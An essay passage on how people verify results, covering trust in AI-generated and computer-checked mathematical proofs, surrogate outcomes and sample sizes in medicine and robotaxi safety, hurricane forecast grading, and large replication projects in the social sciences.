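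Critics replied that Tymoczko's standard would also make much of traditional mathematics empirical, because anyone who does a long calculation by hand relies on not having made a mistake. Swart (1980) held that mathematical truths don't depend on experience, however people arrive at them. Yet he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, so he evidently thought the computer's part in the proof made some difference.

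In 2005 Gonthier finished a formal proof of the whole four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, and Cook reports that everyone is now satisfied that the theorem is true. But he adds that no proof has yet let a reader see why four colours are enough. Thomas, who helped write the 1995 proof, also called the result "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", as quoted by the forum user jasonhong. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says that Thurston's 1994 essay on proof and progress starts by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding. On this view, a longer list of true statements is not in itself the goal of mathematicians.

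### Believing a proof because people use it

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a broader case against unread proofs. They argued that a proof is a message. A mathematician who has found one tells colleagues, then circulates a draft, then sends it to a journal. Readers put the argument into their own words, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and their confidence grows each time it holds up. In 1964, for example, Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing that hardly anyone understood. Others connected it with familiar ideas in algebra and logic, and by 1979 graduate students routinely studied it.

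They argued that formal proofs about programs can't go through this process because nobody can really read them. People can believe such a proof only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

Some of their own examples weaken their argument. In one, an American and a Japanese group of mathematicians published contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's long calculations. Eventually a third group's proof supported the Americans. If both sides had been able to write their proofs in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the faulty one.

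A more recent case also shows how slowly people can check a proof. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading Masullo's proof for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the posting, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

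One critic, in a letter to the same journal, thought the 1979 paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, partly because it took the most naive supporters of verification as typical. That judgement has held up. Trust in a formal proof need not be blind, since people can attack the checker, repair it and run the proof through others, as they did with the Riemann proof. But De Millo and colleagues were right that a proof nobody reads can't pass on ideas.

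People can still understand part of a proof that relies on a computer. Lipton recalls in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Haken came to Yale to explain the four-colour proof. Haken could explain the strategy, even though nobody could check the cases by hand.

### An answer or a solution?

Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how far people had "digested" them. All three relied heavily on AI:

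| Result | What people could read |
|---|---|
| Solutions of the Euler equations, for fluids without friction, can blow up | A human-readable proof, also formalized in Lean |
| Solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, for fluids with friction, can blow up | A paper with a clear general strategy, but still in need of proper writing, and a Lean version |
| The Riemann hypothesis and its generalization | Lean code only |

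He expected digesting the third to take some time, but noted that it had a human author who could help.

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and share. They think a genuine proof has to be both. In their view, OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof from September was an answer, but it was not yet clear that it was also a solution. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem and says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

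They hold people to the same standard. An argument can convey a grand idea and still have gaps. They recall a complaint that one of Thurston's famous theorems had become a roadblock for others because he had not published complete proofs.

Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, gives what seems to me the natural reply, though he partly sympathises with the view he is answering. He thinks knowing that a statement is true is valuable, sometimes enormously so, whether or not he finds the proof illuminating. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years and he couldn't see why the answer was true, he would regard the work as unfinished, but he would still know the answer. Described this way, much of the disagreement with De Toffoli and Duede is about the word "proof".

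De Toffoli and Duede also make a stronger argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check every step herself. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, likewise writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority.

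Friedman illustrates what he wants instead with a borrowed example, the fact that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses three times, and when she fails, she will probably see why it is impossible. A message that Lean has accepted the theorem would not show her why it is true.

This argument works much better for experts than for anyone else. A non-expert can't follow a research paper on the Euler equations or Alpöge's code, so she has to take even a well-written proof on trust. With a proof checker, she needs experts only to tell her what the formal statement means.

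### Reliability and the public good

Thomas Hales, who spent years formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares instead that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. People who have never read the proof of a theorem in Mathlib can still cite the theorem in their own proofs. Volunteers built on the Riemann proof in this way when they derived Robin's inequality from it.

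Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Kempe's mistake supports the claim that it isn't necessary. His proof was wrong, but people understood it and built the correct proof from his method. Hales can rightly answer that nobody should have relied on the theorem in the meantime.

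András Juhász of Oxford wants public mathematical knowledge to grow, whoever finds it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he compares mathematicians who would keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they value the slow process of finding one. He thinks it would be wrong to delay the answers if the problems matter to the public, and awkward to ask for funding if they don't.

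The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. A cure helps the patient even if no doctor knows how it works, but a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations would hardly change how anyone forecasts the weather. Tao (2026) explained in a Mastodon post that this is because engineers already know from experience how well their methods work. Most of the benefit would come from the ideas the proof gives other mathematicians. Juhász seems to accept this, since he has in mind a "checkable, human-readable proof" with techniques that people can study. His argument therefore strongly supports using AI, but it doesn't show that a proof in Lean alone is enough.

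### What goes missing

The most obvious loss is of reusable methods. People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they can't apply the proof's techniques to other problems. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, complained that OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, had advanced science or just solved a problem. The answer was that Perelman's techniques had since found other uses.

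Mathematicians may also lose their sense of which conditions a theorem needs. Friedman once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who worked out in one conversation that certain conditions would be necessary, a conclusion that had taken Friedman and his adviser several months to reach. Friedman attributes the difference to mental pictures that the older mathematician had tested and refined over many years.

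A proof checker can replace part of this skill. Anyone can delete a condition from a theorem in Lean and see whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the theorem didn't need the condition. If it doesn't, a different proof might still work without it. To show that the small theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 needs x to be at least −1, somebody has to find a counterexample, such as x = −2, which gives −9.

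Teachers are also worse off, because they can tell students that four colours are enough but can't explain why. This matters less to people who only want to use a result. Another reader of the same blog compared Lean proofs to software that solves integrals, which gives no insight into how it got the answer but is what many applied mathematicians need.

A fourth loss is the chance to notice, while working through a proof, that a definition or formal statement is wrong. Non-experts are most exposed to this loss because they depend on experts to notice such errors. Tao's mistranslated inequality was oddly easy to prove, a warning that people would miss if nobody worked through the proof. Idrissi similarly worries that an extra condition can slip into a written AI argument amid a lot of sensible mathematics, and he finds that spotting it takes expertise.

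### Formalizing by hand, and reading afterwards

Formalization has sometimes increased understanding. In July 2019 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, spent five days working out a proof in his head. The theorem supports a new foundation for parts of geometry and analysis. The proof had so many parts to keep track of that he wasn't sure it was right. He asked the Lean community to help check it, and the project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

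Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how roughly a dozen mathematicians, led by Johan Commelin, divided the proof into pieces and wrote them in Lean. One of them, Bhavik Mehta, spent a week on a single intermediate result from his own field. Scholze was always available to answer questions. On 29 May 2021, Lean accepted the part he had doubted most.

Scholze had the ideas but lacked certainty, the reverse of Alpöge's situation. The people who wrote the Lean code also had to understand their pieces well enough to spell them out. Gonthier had the same experience with the four-colour theorem. He had to make every step explicit, and the amount of detail forced him to look for symmetries and simplifications. He ended up with what seems to be a new definition of which maps can lie flat on a plane. He wrote that formal proof "compels us to understand why a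 proof works".

When AI writes a formal proof, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody has to look for simplifications to save labour. The Liquid Tensor Experiment and Gonthier's project therefore show what people gain by formalizing a proof themselves, but they are poor guides to what people learn from a formal proof they are given.

A better test is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because there the machine's proof came first. The conjecture is about how much a result can depend on single bits, meaning zeros and ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

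f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that some bit always has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are, as long as f stays between 0 and 1, varies enough and multiplies only a few bits together at a time.

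This matters for quantum computers because a formula of this kind gives the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes". An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit left and stop when the rest hardly matter. If the conjecture is true, it never has to read very many bits, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

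On 6 November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a prediction about quantum computers. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean had accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case of the prediction in August were already reading the proof.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues' explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), is dated the next day. In fewer than 30 pages, it divides the argument into four main steps and connects each with earlier work. Blanc and colleagues accepted a weaker numerical bound than the original proof gives to make the ideas easier to see. They also used Anthropic's public models while working out how the proof goes.

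Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof himself. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes it because of the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through it.

So people can understand a machine's proof within weeks, at least if it is short, builds on published ideas and has readers who were just working on the problem. The Riemann proof is much harder to understand. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

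### Making authors explain

Researchers may now have less reason to explain a proof before announcing it. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post on Navier-Stokes and Lean, observed that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others could follow.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to counter the trend towards proofs that nobody understands. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that with AI, people can solve important open questions without understanding the question, the field or the reasons for asking. For the 2027 conference, STOC therefore requires a video for every paper in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. The author has to be visible and may use AI to prepare the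 slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video is itself an outcome check, one that tests understanding. It could produce false accepts, because an author can rehearse an explanation written by an AI system and viewers can't question a recording. It could also produce false rejects, if a good mathematician explains a sound proof badly. Judging the talks also takes experts. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so at 25 minutes each the videos would run for nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee calls its new rules experiments, and it is too early to know how well this one works.

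Other people work on the proofs themselves. Hales mentions that pruning cut a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The Riemann proof also has a compact edition. Shortening helps whoever has to run the checkers, but a short proof in Lean can still be unreadable. Blanc and colleagues aimed for clarity instead, and proved a weaker version of the theorem to achieve it.

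Clear explanations also take time. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been reworking AI-assisted arguments about fluids for weeks when they had to publish earlier than planned. Tao (2026) learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster by telephone, much as De Millo and colleagues described.

### How a lasting loss would show

The evidence for a lasting loss is so far mostly prediction. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Researchers could test this by following comparable problems, some solved by people and some by AI, for several years and counting how often later papers reuse the methods. They could also record how long a readable explanation takes to appear, whether students still enter the field, and whether mathematicians get worse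 at catching wrong formal statements. The AI proofs are only months old, so such a comparison could not show much yet.

Fifty years after the four-colour theorem was proved by computer, it still lacks a proof that shows why it is true. The use of a computer may not be the reason, since there may be no such proof. Mathematicians kept working on the subject after the computer proof. They simplified it, and Thomas reported progress on several generalizations.

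The early signs from Navier-Stokes don't support Tao's fear either. OpenAI's solution was for a fluid acted on by an outside force. By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI to prove that blowup can happen without any such force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written the human-readable proof for the Euler equations that Tao put at the top of his list.

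## Measuring results in the world

Even if every price is right, a shop owner has to watch what customers do to learn whether her discounts are profitable. She has to choose what to count, what to compare it with, how many customers to include and how long to keep measuring. If she counts visits, she may miss that profit is falling. If she compares December with November, Christmas shopping will make the discounts look good. With only ten customers, one big spender can decide the result, and after only a week she can't tell whether people are coming back or just stocking up.

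Doctors, transport researchers and weather forecasters face the same four choices, with more at stake.

### What to measure

People often measure a surrogate, which stands in for the result that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they often had extra, irregular heartbeats. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, which a doctor could confirm from a day's recording of the heart. Many doctors prescribed the drugs because they believed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths.

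The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) counted deaths. Its doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose irregular beats went away. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a dummy pill. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on dummy pills.

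All those patients had passed the surrogate check, yet the drugs more than doubled their risk of death. The irregular beats were a sign of heart damage, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also cause a different, deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. People could count the deaths without understanding any of this, but someone first had to doubt the surrogate enough to run the trial.

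### Against what comparison

The comparison in CAST was fair because random assignment made the two groups of patients alike. Nobody randomly assigns car journeys to human drivers and driverless taxis, so researchers have to construct a fair comparison themselves.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes that injured somebody per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate.

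The Waymo figure is close to a plain count, because US rules oblige the company to report its crashes. The human figure depends on a series of expert decisions. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, describe most of them. All of these researchers work for Waymo. In outline, the company's method is as follows:

1. Compare crashes with injuries. Waymo has had to report even scratches, while most small crashes between human drivers leave no record.
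2. Use police records and mileage from the areas where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways, heavy lorries and motorcycles.
3. Count the vehicles that crashed instead of the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100.
4. Add the crashes that police never hear about. A federal agency puts these at 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.
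5. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. These tend to be dense, and people crash more there. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, found that this raised the human rate in San Francisco by 10 to 47 percent, depending on the severity of the crashes.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The average US crash involves 1.78 vehicles, so anyone who compares the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of human crashes makes human drivers look much safer than they are. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications.

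The fourth and fifth steps mostly raise the human rate, so part of the 82 percent reduction comes from them. Without the unreported crashes, the human rate falls to 2.56 and the reduction to 74 percent. If one also removes a 47 percent adjustment for busy districts in every city, the largest that Chen and colleagues reported, the reduction is still about 62 percent. The experts' choices affect the size of the benefit, but only much bigger errors would eliminate it.

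Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* criticizes the research because Waymo employees co-wrote much of it and nearly all the early miles were on city streets, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways for human drivers too, so the difference in roads doesn't bias the result, but the 82 percent applies only to city streets. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, points out that most of the data comes from places like Phoenix and the Bay Area, where snowstorms are rare.

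The worry about company research is easier to answer, because outsiders have repeated the comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They removed the driverless crashes that police would normally have missed, instead of adding the human crashes that police had missed. To do this, they read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents. For each real crash on a public road, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent. In about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer with injuries.

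The two studies agree closely on injuries, although the rates behind their percentages differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues included the whole urban area, Oakland among it, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They also got a lower rate for Waymo, 0.31 instead of 0.67, partly because they discarded minor crashes. Combining one rate from each study would give a reduction in San Francisco of either 47 or 95 percent. A non-expert can do the division but would need a traffic researcher to tell her which rates belong together.

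Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off in a bad enough crash whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off are also down by 82 percent, which answers most of the objection.

Outsiders can't make this comparison for other robotaxi companies, because companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common measure for the industry's safety claims.

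### Over how many cases

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so one fewer crash would have cut it to about half the human rate.

A simple rule shows how much a record without any failures can prove. Suppose a program gets a share p of all orders wrong. The chance that it gets n orders in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which such a run would be a 5 percent fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

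(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the discount program has handled 300 orders without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. With any higher rate, the chance of at least one mistake by now would have been above 95 percent. Statisticians say that the rate is at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The shop owner's original twenty orders rule out only error rates above about 14 percent. (The same formula gives 3/20, or 15 percent, because it is slightly off for so few orders.) Even that assumes that the orders were independent and typical of what customers buy, which isn't true of orders she made up herself.

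Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that this would take 100 cars, driving day and night, more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the safety of such cars before they went into use.

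Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that distance, but the calculation assumes nobody has died. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* counts two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in the first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed him. Neither death seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the human rate includes deaths like these, so a fair count must include them too. With two deaths, the limit of 3/n becomes about 6.3/n, and the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles.

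With so few deaths, the result depends heavily on how they are counted. Human-driven cars are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, and Waymo's two crashes work out to one every 63.5 million. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which leaves Waymo with 0.47 deaths, or one every 270 million miles. The human figure on that basis is one every 80 million. So the same two crashes make Waymo look either slightly safer than human drivers or more than three times as safe. The Argument was replying to a Bloomberg article that had mixed the two methods and made Waymo's record look twice as bad as it was.

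Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive before a real difference from human drivers would probably show up:

| Outcome | Miles needed if the driverless rate is half the human rate | Miles needed if it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 15 million | 3.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 240 million | 56 million |
| Death | 1,450 million | 340 million |

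Waymo therefore has more than enough miles to judge injuries, but it says it has too few to judge deaths. Koopman thinks judging deaths will take a billion miles.

The Argument replies that if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people, they very probably kill fewer too. This uses injuries as a surrogate for deaths. CAST is a reason to be careful with surrogates, but the link is much closer here because the same collisions cause both injuries and deaths. Crashes with a serious injury or a death, which Waymo counts together, are down by 95 percent, from an expected 58 or so to about three. The inference could still fail if a rare software fault caused a few very deadly crashes. I think it is probably right, but measuring the effect on deaths directly will require more miles of driving.

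### Surgeons and small numbers

A surgeon may have too few cases for anyone to tell poor performance from bad luck. Suppose 3 percent of patients normally die after a certain operation, and a hospital wants to know whether one of its surgeons has twice that death rate. Over a year with 50 operations, the expected number of deaths for an average surgeon is 1.5. But almost one in five average surgeons will have three or more deaths by chance alone, which is at least double the normal rate.

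In 260 operations, an average surgeon can be expected to have about 8 patient deaths, and a surgeon with twice the average death rate about 16. Suppose the hospital investigates every surgeon with 13 or more deaths. Although this meets the usual standards in statistics, the hospital will still wrongly suspect about 5 in 100 average surgeons and miss about 20 in 100 of those with the doubled rate.

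Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) did a similar calculation for seven operations whose death rates a US government agency had recommended as a measure of hospital quality. They then looked up how many hospitals performed enough of each operation over three years to reveal a doubled death rate:

| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the skull | 64 | 33% |
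| Removing part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removing part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Heart surgery on children | 138 | 25% |
| Repairing the main artery in the abdomen | 195 | 8% |
| Heart bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Hip replacement needs so many cases because only 0.3 percent of patients die. Heart bypass is the only operation for which most hospitals' death rates could reveal a serious problem. The table covers whole hospitals, and a single surgeon's figures would be even less informative.

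A perfect record can be especially misleading. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes a study of hospitals that had reported no deaths for an operation. Their later patients were about as likely to die as patients elsewhere, except after pancreatic cancer surgery, where their death rate was higher (11.2 percent compared with 8.7). The hospitals with perfect records had done fewer operations. A hospital with the usual 8.7 percent death rate has about a one in six chance of having no deaths in twenty operations. Respectful Insolence's *Surgery past performance is no guarantee* (2008) quotes the researchers' observation that people "focus on numerators and ignore the size of the denominator". A patient can check a perfect record by asking how many operations it covers and dividing 3 by that number, which gives roughly the highest death rate that is plausible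 given no deaths.

*Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) discusses how hospitals can get larger samples by pooling several operations. But a pooled rate helps a patient who needs one of those operations only if hospitals that do well at the others also do well at that one. Statisticians also have to adjust for how ill the patients were, since a hospital could otherwise improve its figures by choosing healthier patients.

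### For how long

A surgeon who does 50 operations a year takes more than five years to reach 260. By then the way she works may have changed, and patients will have had to choose a surgeon in the meantime. A longer period gives more cases, but the older ones may not reflect how the person or product being judged performs now.

Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software, because each version alone has too few miles to judge. More than four fifths of its driverless miles date from after 2024, so the total mostly reflects recent versions, but it could hide a fault introduced by the latest update. Careful checking also takes time. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues published a study of crashes up to December 2024, and they consider their method of reading every report unsustainable as the fleets grow.

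In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one researcher objects to how Kalra and Paddock set up the problem. The researcher argues that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so the miles driven should add to the confidence engineers already had from their precautions and tests. This is more realistic and could shorten the wait. But the final confidence then depends heavily on the earlier evidence, and someone who can only count crashes can't judge that evidence.

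### Hurricanes

Forecasts of a hurricane's path are much easier to check. If a model predicts on Monday where the centre of a storm will be on Saturday, and the centre is then 200 km from that point, the error is 200 km. Rival models forecast the same storm for the same hour, so readers can compare their errors without adjusting for some cases being harder than others. Forecasters issue new predictions every few hours, which adds up to hundreds in a busy season, and anyone can check each one within days. These predictions aren't fully independent, since a model that misjudges a storm on Monday will probably misjudge it on Tuesday too.

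Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's AI model had so far that season predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead. Anyone with a map and a ruler can confirm such a ranking, even if they couldn't build the model or explain how it works.

Checking a hurricane forecast requires the storm's true path, which experts have to work out. A storm's exact position can be hard to determine, especially when the storm is weak and far from land. After each storm, the center's specialists review satellite images, radar and measurements from aircraft and ships, then decide on an official position for every six hours. For a weak storm at sea, that position may be wrong by tens of kilometres. This matters little for a five-day forecast that misses by hundreds of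 kilometres, but it can make it hard to tell which of two good one-day forecasts was better. The center is also grading its own forecasts, though DeepMind's model still beat them.

Choosing the measure takes judgement too. An error of 100 km in a storm's predicted path counts the same in the middle of the Atlantic as it does near Miami, where it may determine whether the city has to evacuate. Measuring the path also leaves out the storm's strength, which Lowry found DeepMind's model predicted only about as well as the official forecasts did. A mayor who has to order an evacuation could not have built either forecast, but she knows better than the modellers which errors would lead to deaths in her city.

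## Reproducing a result

Anyone with a map can grade a hurricane forecast once the storm has passed. For most research findings no such moment comes, so researchers check them by doing some or all of the work again. They can do this in three ways, which Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) calls tests of reproducibility, robustness and replicability:

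1. Reproducibility: run the same analysis on the same data.
2. Robustness: analyse the same data in another reasonable way.
3. Replicability: ask the same question with new data.

A hypothetical study shows which errors each of these can reveal. A researcher picks 94 customers of a bakery and gives loyalty cards to 47 of them, chosen at random. She reports that over the next month the cardholders came in 7 times on average and the others 4 times.

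The study has two faults. One cardholder moved away, and the researcher typed 99 to mark the missing number, but her program counted it as 99 visits. The other 46 cardholders averaged 5 visits, so the program calculated an average of (46 × 5 + 99) ÷ 47 = 7. The second fault is that, by chance, more of the keen customers got a card. Cards make no difference at this bakery, and in the long run both groups would average 4 visits.

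| Procedure | Cardholders' visits | Others' visits | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run her program on her data | 7 | 4 | None |
| Write a new program for her data | 5 | 4 | The coding error |
| Repeat the study with new customers and a new program | about 4 | about 4 | The lucky sample |

Rerunning the program would still catch a misprint or a result that did not come from these data. A fresh analysis catches the 99 only if the second analyst handles it correctly. Repeating the study with new customers shows that the effect has gone, but not whether luck, an error or a change at the bakery explains the difference. If the second team reuses the old program and one of its cardholders also moves away, the cardholders' average comes out at about 6, and the finding seems to hold.

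Some faults go undetected in all three procedures. Suppose the till counts cardholders' visits automatically, while the staff write down everyone else's and forget some. Every repetition would then find that cardholders come more often, even if they don't. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, warn that a replication can use the same faulty measure as the original study and so confirm a misinterpretation.

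### How often findings hold up

Large-scale checking of this kind became prominent in 2015, when *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* reported the Open Science Collaboration's attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals with new data. Of the original studies, 97 percent had statistically significant results, meaning that results at least as strong would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36 percent of the replications had significant results, and effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the original studies.

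The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has since applied all three procedures to social and behavioural research from 2009 to 2018. Its 865 researchers published their main results in April 2026.

The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers, so researchers often could not begin to rerun an analysis. They reproduced the published result precisely for 54 percent of the 143 papers they tested, and at least roughly for 74 percent. These figures rose to 77 and 91 percent when the original authors had shared both data and code, and fell to 11 and 38 percent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

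To test whether conclusions hold up under reanalysis, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. Of the 504 new analyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. Effect sizes matched the originals less often. Only 34 percent of the comparable estimates fell within a narrow margin of the original, and 57 percent within a margin four times as wide.

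The team included only studies whose published analysis it could reproduce. Even so, all the analysts backed the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half backed it in 80.

Tyner and colleagues took the third route with 164 papers, using either newly collected data or existing data that the original studies had not used. The usual criterion for replication is a significant result in the same direction, and 49 percent of the papers met it. For another 40 percent, the replication showed no clear effect, and for 10 percent it showed a significant effect that contradicted the original.

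### What counts as success

The 49 percent figure depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent.

Their typical figures show how one replication can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. The median original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The median replication had 545 participants and found 0.10. If one pair of studies had exactly these numbers, the replication would succeed by the usual criterion, because its result is significant and points the same way as the original. It would fail by the criterion that the original result must lie within the replication's 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit its data, because that interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18. Pooling both studies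 would again give a clearly significant result.

Four of the criteria allow a comparison with 2015:

| Criterion of success | Open Science Collaboration, 100 psychology studies | Tyner and colleagues, up to 164 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replication is significant (in the same direction, for the later project) | 36% | 49% |
| Original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval | 47% | 29% |
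| Researchers judge that it replicated | 39% | 51% |
| Original and replication are significant when pooled | 68% | 75% |

The later project did better on three of the criteria and much worse on the other, so someone could cite the results to argue either that research had improved or that it had declined. The confidence interval is an especially awkward criterion because a larger replication has a narrower interval. The original effect can more easily fall outside a narrower interval, so better replications can lower the success rate.

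Pooling has the opposite problem, because it includes the original evidence when testing the original result. That is unfair if journals prefer positive results. They evidently do, since about 90 percent of the results that Tyner and colleagues sampled from 200 papers were significant. A literature selected this way will contain some lucky samples like the one at the bakery. Tyner and colleagues also chose only positive results to replicate, so they expected some effects to shrink even if nobody had made a mistake.

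### The skill that reproduction needs

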